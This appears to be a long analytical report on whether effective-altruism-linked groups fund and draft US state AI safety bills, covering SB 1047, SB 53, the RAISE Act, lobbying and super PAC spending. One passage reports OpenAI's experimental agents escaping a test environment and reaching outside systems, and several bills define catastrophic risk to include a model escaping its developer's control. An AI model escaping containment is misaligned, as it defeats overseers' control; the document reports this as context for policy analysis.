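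Secure AI Project has closer personal ties to effective altruism. Its chief executive and co-founder, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, then ran the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist charity, until FTX collapsed. His colleague Howie Lempel spent about a year as a senior adviser at Coefficient. Given his career, Beckstead very likely shares much of Coefficient's thinking about AI risk, but that doesn't show who funds his group now. The Examiner wrote of "considerable links" to Moskovitz but cited no grant from him.

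Lobbying registers help show when a group took an interest in a state. Andrew Doris, an analyst at Secure AI Project, registered as a lobbyist in Utah in October 2025, three months before Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 and before Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign. The group was therefore probably working in Utah before the bill was public, but the date doesn't show whether Fiefia or the lobbyists had the idea first.

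### The Stanford Review's investigation

In October 2026 The Stanford Review published one of the most ambitious attempts to trace the network. It focused on a national campaign for slower AI development, but the chain it traced includes Encode and two of Encode's funders.

In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Encode and the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards helped organise. In August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a report on the incident. In September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. The Review found people with ties to effective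 altruism at each step and concluded that the whole effort was "premeditated".

Some of these ties are solid. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, founded an effective altruism society at Exeter. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, co-founded a similar group at Berkeley and used to work at Coefficient. These ties show that effective altruists are prominent in AI safety research, but several other claimed links are wrong or much weaker than they look.

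The Review says that Tallinn founded and currently leads both the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The institute's *Our people* page lists Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Max Tegmark as founder and chair. Tallinn is one of its five board members. The Review's description is more accurate for the fund, which has given away $141 million since 2019, mostly Tallinn's money, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*. However, six to twelve recommenders help choose the fund's grants.

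The link to Guidelight is through one of its leaders, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. The Review wrote that he had "worked at" the Roots of Progress Institute and called its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist". The institute lists Adler as a fellow, which is a weaker connection than a job. Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* describes the fellowship as a programme for people who write about progress.

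The Review got Crawford's beliefs wrong. He has written that he is not an altruist, and he belongs to "progress studies", a movement that wants faster scientific and economic progress. In *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*, Causey asked him whether the movement had become too closely associated with effective altruism. Crawford answered that he had become interested in progress when he knew nothing about effective altruism, and that the communities only partly overlap. Collier and Crawford also discuss the two as separate movements in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*. The Review might still have had a case about funding, because *Progress Studies Vs EA*, a post by an effective altruist, says that some of the money behind Crawford's organisation seems to have come from EA sources.

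Page Hedley, Guidelight's other leader, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, which is fair evidence of his sympathies. The Review adds that he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. But the Review also says he held that post from 2024 to 2025, and the Future Fund had collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before he arrived.

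The Review also reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who each introduced an AI bill two days after the disclosure, had accepted donations "from Anthropic". Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so lists of a politician's top contributors normally combine gifts from a company's employees and its political action committee. Anthropic's committee, AnthroPAC, dates from April 2026 and is funded by voluntary employee contributions, capped at $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Obernolte's support for preemption also makes him an unlikely ally, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had already attacked the draft his bill was based on.

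The Review's best evidence of coordination concerns Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his warning on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people, including Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, reposted the warning within 15 minutes. They may have found it through the interview, but they more likely had advance notice. Coxon evidently planned his exit with the Journal and probably told some sympathisers, as people who resign in protest often do. The timing does not suggest that the same people planned the letter, the report or Amodei's essay.

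More generally, ties to EA are very weak evidence of a joint plan, because a small number of donors have paid for much of AI safety research. Suppose nine in ten people in the field have a tie to an EA donor, employer or forum. A critic who picks any ten people in the field will find about nine with ties, whether those ten are working together or have never met. The Review made ties even easier to find by counting former flatmates and ex-partners.

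A shared funder is relevant evidence because groups that depend on the same donor have a reason not to offend it, and donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them. A person's former employer can show where they learned the subject and whom they know. A current job is stronger evidence than a past one that two groups are working together.

Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a campaign that started in August 2026, was recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges and offering organisers $2,000 a week. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also worked for the Center for AI Safety at the time, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said the campaign originated at the Center. Irreplaceable's website names no donors. The campaign is a much better lead than a writing fellowship, though it concerns student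 protests and not a state bill.

### Industry money in Sacramento

Technology companies and their investors work through the same kinds of organisation as the safety groups. Trade associations do much of the lobbying in Sacramento. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* reports that in the first half of 2025 TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent about $200,000 on lobbying there, the Computer & Communications Industry Association spent $60,000, and the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $40,000. The network also spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital advertisements in California.

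The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against the large technology companies, and it collected these numbers during a fight over a bill on children's chatbots. Its lobbying totals are not broken down by bill, so they don't show how much was spent on SB 53. They also exclude the last weeks of the session, when lobbying is usually heaviest. Individual companies also spent their own money. In September 2025, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cited a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic ties within a year.

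Elections involve far larger sums. In August 2025 Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, launched a super PAC for California races, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It soon added another, the American Technology Excellence Project, to fight AI laws in other states. Meta promised "tens of millions" for each. If the safety groups are using state politics to set AI policy, Meta is doing the same.

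### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

The two best-known AI political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of their money on races for Congress. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules, consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* has the latest totals.

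| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Critics of the EA-aligned network usually describe it as rich, while sympathisers see it as outmatched. The sympathisers' view was plausible in the spring, when Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* compared the network to a paper tiger. By November the network had outspent its rival, Leading the Future. Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but this means little because many of them were in safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested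 general-election races.

Campaign spending did not guarantee a candidate's agreement, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Anthropic's part in funding Public First Action is smaller than critics often say. The Stanford Review described Public First as "primarily" funded by Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By 30 June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's share was at most a quarter. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. Even if nobody else gave in those three weeks, its share would have been under 40 percent. The fundraising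 total comes from Public First Action itself, and outsiders can't check it against a public donor list.

Anthropic also ruled out using either gift to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate. The money may still have helped campaigns indirectly by covering other costs, leaving more of the remaining donations for them. Public First Action can still spend the $40 million on public education and policy work. That work can include support for state bills, so it matters more to the accusation about statehouses than election spending does.

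Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed the restriction on the first gift until Transformer asked about it. Many news outlets had assumed that Anthropic was paying for campaign advertisements, and the mistake probably helped Public First by making it look stronger than it was.

The network has also been poor at disclosing its donors. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs by the spring. Anthropic's gift could not be used for this, so the money must have come from other donors. Only six people had given to the super PACs under their own names. They included Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Transformer linked others to effective altruism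 and the Bay Area's AI safety community.

This is the best evidence so far that the network hides something. The practice is legal and common, as Cohen pointed out, but it fits poorly with a group that lists transparency as its top AI policy issue. Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that keeps its donors private.

### The Bores race

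The two networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act and ran for an open congressional seat in Manhattan in 2026. In November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the act, Leading the Future entered the race against him to show other politicians that regulating AI could end their careers.

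Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, published the day after the Democratic primary of 23 June, reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against Bores and that groups favouring AI safety rules had spent more than $19 million for him. The $19 million included over $13 million from Public First's Democratic super PAC, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC. The donors to DREAM NYC were AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety. NDTV Profit later gave a higher figure of $15 million for Public First's spending on Bores.

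Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by about 35 percent to 39, despite the millions the safety groups spent to support him. Leading the Future claimed no great victory, and it is hard to attribute the result to its spending. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and of Hochul, his former boss, whom he had served as director of policy. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known, since his odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 percent on the day before the vote.

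Campaign spending gives the network some influence over which bills state legislators introduce, even if nobody asks for anything in return, because a legislator who carries an AI bill can now hope for serious help in a later campaign. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and backed Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law. Both won seats in Congress. In Bores's case, though, most of the money arrived long after the RAISE Act had passed, and much of it was a response to Leading the Future's attack.

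The race also hurt the industry's network. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year, but he dropped a plan to give another $25 million after pressure from OpenAI employees. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### A friendly warning about concentrated money

It is hard to tell from these totals how much safety money reaches the states. In the summer of 2025 nomadsvagabonds, a sympathiser, complained in *The $100 Million Tell* that safety organisations had spent heavily on fellowships, research and white papers and "drastically under-invested" in state lobbying. The essay urged longtermist funders to pay for a central office that would supply legal templates and training to small teams in each state. Critics could quote that as a plan for the organised operation they describe, but someone who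 believed the operation already existed would have had little reason to propose it.

By the following summer, the worry had shifted to the effects of a large influx of money. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and is sympathetic to the cause, expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their firms went public and to spend the money on AI safety. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Leicht warned that political money which flows "too narrowly and visibly" rouses opponents and invites suspicion. He thought that only a handful of Washington groups were ready to receive the money, that most of them used the same tactics, and that they had strong reasons to protect their position.

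Leicht's example was the fight over Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, which paired preemption with federal safety rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which shares co-founder Brad Carson with Public First Action, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements left out the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He feared other politicians would conclude that proposing any new idea about AI safety would bring attack advertisements. Leicht admitted that he had liked the draft, so he was not a neutral judge of the campaign.

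Leicht's account supports part of the accusation, since he also sees a few connected organisations with a common strategy. It fits less well with the claim that a movement is imposing its philosophy. He complained that the safety groups had tied themselves to child-safety campaigners, unions and populists who cared about other things and would never accept a deal giving up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. He wanted donors to fund more groups with more varied politics, including some that would have supported the draft.

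## How California's SB 1047 was drafted and defeated

Claim 2, that the network originates state bills, depends on who had the idea for a bill and who wrote it, not just on who funded a group. Critics first made that claim about SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. People on both sides have described how the bill came about, so its origins are clearer than those of most state legislation.

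### From San Francisco salons to an outline

Scott Wiener represented San Francisco in the state Senate and was best known for his housing laws. On the legal podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), he said that people he trusted, including people at AI companies and start-up founders, had asked to talk to him about AI safety. He then went to a series of dinners and salons. The guests worried that the public was relying on companies' voluntary promises, and they wanted to explore a policy response.

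The rationalist writer Scott Alexander recounts on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that someone asked his former girlfriend to explain AI risk to a state senator. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to the senator's office, and a few months later she heard that he had taken it to heart. Alexander doesn't say who arranged the meeting, but his account means that at least one approach to Wiener came from people close to the movement.

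In September 2023 Wiener published SB 294, an "intent bill", which outlines a proposal so others can comment on it. He says he texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back.

Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* in May 2024 that the Center had created the Action Fund partly because policymakers including Wiener kept contacting it and a charity could do only limited policy work. He said that after publishing the intent bill, Wiener approached the Action Fund and two other groups for help fleshing it out. Calvin later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that Wiener had become interested in the risks himself and that the sponsors then put "technical meat on the bones".

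Accounts differ slightly on the order of events. Pirate Wires, a pro-technology news site, wrote that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill. But an editor's note on the article quotes Calvin as saying that the Action Fund, a lobbying group, came after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". Critics and sponsors agree that Wiener contacted the Center first.

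None of these accounts shows who helped Wiener write the 2023 outline, which he says was largely consistent with SB 1047. The sponsors may have filled in a plan his office wrote alone, or the Center may already have been advising him, in which case its influence started earlier than Calvin suggests.

### Who wrote the text

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* named the bill's three sponsors the next day: the Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California.

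Pirate Wires said the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Dean Ball made the same claim about the Center itself in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. Ball was then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and became one of the bill's most prominent critics. Both articles rely on Calvin's description of the sponsors' role and on the conduct of the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who explained the provisions in detail online soon after the bill appeared and testified for it in July. Neither article presents a draft or an email showing who wrote the bill.

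Calvin said the sponsors gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account is compatible with much of the critics' version, because a group can write most of a bill's technical provisions while the legislator decides which to keep. The Action Fund probably wrote much of the text, since it was the only sponsor attached to an AI research organisation. After the veto, Wiener said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He was defending the bill's quality, but his remark also implies that outsiders did much of the work.

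The bill's backers were not all effective altruists. By Alexander's account, the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups, came from the network behind Economic Security California, a progressive group that he jokingly described as not "part of our conspiracy". He thought someone had made a deal to combine the two groups' wish lists in one bill. Economic Security California's director, Teri Olle, said in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office that she wanted to hold "Big Tech accountable for their outsized influence and unchecked power", a goal that does not require any interest in longtermism.

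Ball's own article also gives a reason to doubt that the Center dictated the terms. He reports that earlier that year the Center had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 computing operations. SB 1047 set its threshold a thousand times higher, at 10^26. The Center may have accepted this as a first step, but it was still a large concession.

### Wiener's motives

Ball wondered why an ambitious San Francisco politician would antagonize the technology industry. Part of his answer was that Wiener had worked with effective altruists on housing for years. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that campaign for more homebuilding. California YIMBY had received $500,000 of that by the time the group sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills in 2021. Wiener therefore had an ally with the same funder as the Center, but that doesn't show that anyone used the connection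 to interest him in AI. His own account of the salons explains his interest without it.

Ball also said that California's legislators see themselves as the country's technology regulators. Wiener more or less agrees. He told KQED that he would love a single federal law on AI safety but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. He had already written California's net neutrality law for a similar reason.

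Wiener called the fight "exceptionally painful" and said some of his supporters had abandoned him over it. Public First did not help his congressional campaign until two years later. Dropping the bill in 2024 would have been easier, so he probably believed in it.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. No existing model was large enough to qualify while the legislature was considering the bill.

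The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not.

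Before a developer trained a model, the bill required it to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangers and what would trigger a shutdown. Before release, the developer had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

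Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. A court could also award damages.

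Calvin described the bill's requirements as a way to make the companies' voluntary commitments binding. That fairly describes the testing and the safety protocol. But the bill would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed lawsuits to enforce the ban, which went further than requiring them to publish a plan and follow it.

### How the bill changed

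BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August 2024. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the main duties | For developers who could show in advance that a model was not dangerous | None | Assembly privacy committee |
| Outside audits | Not compulsory | Compulsory every year from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee, which first proposed 2028 |
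| Shutdown | Unclear for copies that others had downloaded | Only copies the developer controls | Open-source developers |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A new board and an existing state agency | Anthropic |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Industry critics |
| False statements to the state | Possible perjury | No perjury provision | Industry critics |

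Wiener says that before introducing the bill he sent drafts to people who later opposed it, and that some of them thought it looked reasonable. He hasn't named them, so nobody can check this. Within days of the bill's introduction, Ball attacked it in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, was opposing it in committee by early April. Wiener's memory of near silence for the first three months is therefore not quite right, though the wider fight on social media did come later.

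The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), chaired by Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the bill stricter in June. Its staff wrote that the requirements were "not onerous" and were the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect. The committee's amendments are evidence that other legislators had their own views on the bill.

In a letter of 23 July to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). It mainly asked them to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and to drop most enforcement before any harm occurred. It also objected to the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Calvin said that Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted, though the state's large budget deficit was another reason to drop the division. The final text still allowed the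 attorney general to seek a court order before a catastrophe.

The letter seems to count against claim 1, because critics usually place Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety in the same network, but Anthropic was trying to weaken a bill that the Center's lobbying arm had helped to write. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), published in The Nation, notes Vox's report that safety groups were disappointed. Calvin was more forgiving and said Anthropic deserved credit for engaging. Alexander counts the company among the bill's eventual supporters.

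### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The most personal charge was that Hendrycks could profit from the bill. In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks, who ran one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools that had launched publicly that week. The bill would require testing and audits, which might create customers for Gray Swan. The company already had a contract worth about £129,000 with the British government.

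Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which would check whether a company had followed its own protocol, not judge how good its tests were. He said that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that he was only an adviser there. Pirate Wires found this unconvincing. The company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and even if Gray Swan never audited anyone, developers could buy its tools for the testing that auditors would check.

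Pirate Wires was right about that. The bill could have benefited Gray Swan, and Hendrycks should have dealt with the conflict before campaigning for the bill. The charge that he shaped it for profit is much weaker. The Assembly committee added the requirement for outside audits, although the sponsors may have suggested it. Hendrycks also soon announced that he would divest, as Ball acknowledged, and Alexander says he gave away about $20 million in equity. Few people who backed a bill for money would give up their stake while the bill was still on its way to the governor.

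### The critics and the defenders

Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, raised the ideological objection in response to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. He wrote "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). In that remark he identified some of the supporters without explaining what was wrong with the bill.

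The libertarian magazine Reason made a longer case in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which called SB 1047 the product of "a radical E.A. faction". It discussed the bill alongside a federal proposal from another group, the Center for AI Policy. That proposal would have required permits to develop many AI systems and let an official close the frontier industry for six months. SB 1047 would have done neither. Reason also wrote that developers would have to prove their models could never cause critical harm, but the bill's text at the time required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than certainty. Reason had a stronger point when it complained that so much depended on the word "reasonable". Calvin answered that courts already apply a standard of reasonable care in ordinary negligence cases.

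Other critics attacked the bill's approach and ignored its sponsors' beliefs. Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team, wanted rules against harmful uses of AI, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography. He had spoken to Wiener and thought the amendments did not address his concerns.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community, the developers who publish models for others to download and modify. Wiener had already amended the bill to clarify that the shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Lovely also pointed out that Li did not mention in the article that Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's loudest opponent, had invested in her start-up. Her financial interest was relevant if Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was.

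Ball had a better argument about open source. If a company published a covered model and someone else cheaply fine-tuned it for a harmful purpose, the original developer could still be responsible. A developer has little control over what strangers do with a downloaded model, so it might decide not to publish at all. In June, the Assembly committee similarly wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against as much fine-tuning as the bill then allowed. The change to "reasonable care" reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

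The bill's defenders thought the opposition was better evidence about the industry than about the bill. Lovely argued that companies whose leaders had called for regulation turned against it when a legislator proposed it. Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources among the supporters, noted that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a bill that critics had called a plot by large AI companies to capture their regulator. Their opposition is strong evidence against the capture theory in this case, but it doesn't show whether effective altruists shaped the text.

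The defenders also described the bill's purpose in different ways. Wiener, Olle and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told Lovely that they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction, while Alexander told his readers that the bill was meant to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophe". The sponsors did little to hide the bill's connection to extinction risk. The Assembly committee's published analysis mentions human extinction on its first page and quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement about it. Critics could still see the emphasis on smaller catastrophes as a milder message for the general public.

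### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the members in favour. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition had grown over the summer, even though most of the later amendments softened the bill. Calvin had noticed the same thing outside the legislature, and he suspected that opponents cared less about the details than about stopping a first step that other states might copy.

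Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting or for critical decisions.

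Wiener answered that Newsom faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was time to amend it. The two objections are consistent if Newsom wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of how large a model is. Alexander considered that reading and rejected it, because a terrorist who adapts a model to build a weapon will not obey California's rules on use.

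Alexander blamed Newsom's donors, singling out the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Conway may have influenced the veto, but a donation made three years earlier is poor evidence of why Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom did not mention effective altruism or suggest that the bill was ideological. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He then appointed a group of experts whose report informed SB 53, the successor bill he signed a year later.

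SB 1047 is good evidence that a group with effective altruist funding helped write a major state bill. It gives little support to the claim that such groups plant bills on unsuspecting legislators, because Wiener had taken up the cause and asked for the Center's help. Even with a powerful senator's support, the sponsors could not stop Anthropic from winning concessions or Newsom from vetoing the amended bill.

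## Evidence from bill texts and counts of state laws

SB 1047 never became law, and one bill is too little evidence to tell whether the same groups originate state AI bills in general. Later bills are better documented, and their wording helps to show where each one came from. Counts of state laws show how much of what Sacks called the "state regulatory frenzy" concerns catastrophic risk.

### How SB 53 took shape

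After his veto, Newsom appointed a panel led by Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047 in Fortune. The panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report called for more transparency from developers, a system for reporting serious incidents, independent evaluation and broader protection for whistleblowers. Reviewers of the draft included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of a longtermist institute at Oxford; the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio; and law professors from Stanford and New York University.

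In July Wiener added transparency rules for frontier developers to SB 53, a bill he had introduced earlier. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators that September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and lists Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as its sponsors. Critics are right that groups with effective altruist ties were behind the bill, but its outline came from a panel whose leaders included a prominent opponent of those groups' last bill. The sponsors probably helped to turn the recommendations into legal language, though the analysis does not identify which clauses were theirs.

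To answer the bill's opponents, legislators then dropped compulsory outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies would now submit assessments of the models they use internally to the state confidentially, whereas an earlier version would have made the assessments public. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

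The provisions that remained mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, which results it would consider worrying, how it protects its models from theft and what it would do in an emergency. It must then follow the framework. The law sets no standard for the framework's quality, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

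### One template in three states

New York and Illinois have since passed laws much like California's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as built on "the same core regulatory template". Each applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are almost identical. They cover a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, if a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes its developer's control.

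Utah's HB 286, which the legislature did not pass, is a similar bill. The Better Utah Institute's summary gives the bill's revenue threshold, and the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) gives its penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
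| Plans to publish | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk and child protection |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | To the state's AI office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
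| Outside groups known to have worked on it | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Encode | Encode, Secure AI Project | Secure AI Project |

The last row partly supports claim 2, because at least one of the same two groups appears in every column. But the history of the RAISE Act is some evidence against the idea that the groups took their preferred text from state to state. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher than California's law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, and its penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

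Hochul then negotiated changes before signing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose president had co-led the California panel, wrote that the result "harmonizes directly with existing rules". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that an audit requirement was dropped during months of negotiation that the industry heavily influenced. Copying California therefore weakened New York's law, so the groups that had campaigned for the original bill are unlikely to have pushed for the match.

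Illinois borrowed from both states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) calls the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", a phrase that critics could fairly quote. It is harder to tell who coordinated them. A company that sells the same model in every state saves money if the rules match. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as a de facto national standard, under the name "reverse federalism". Legislators also have a reason to reuse wording that a governor has already signed. The definitions would probably match whether advocates, companies or cautious legislators were in charge, so the match doesn't help much in telling which of them was.

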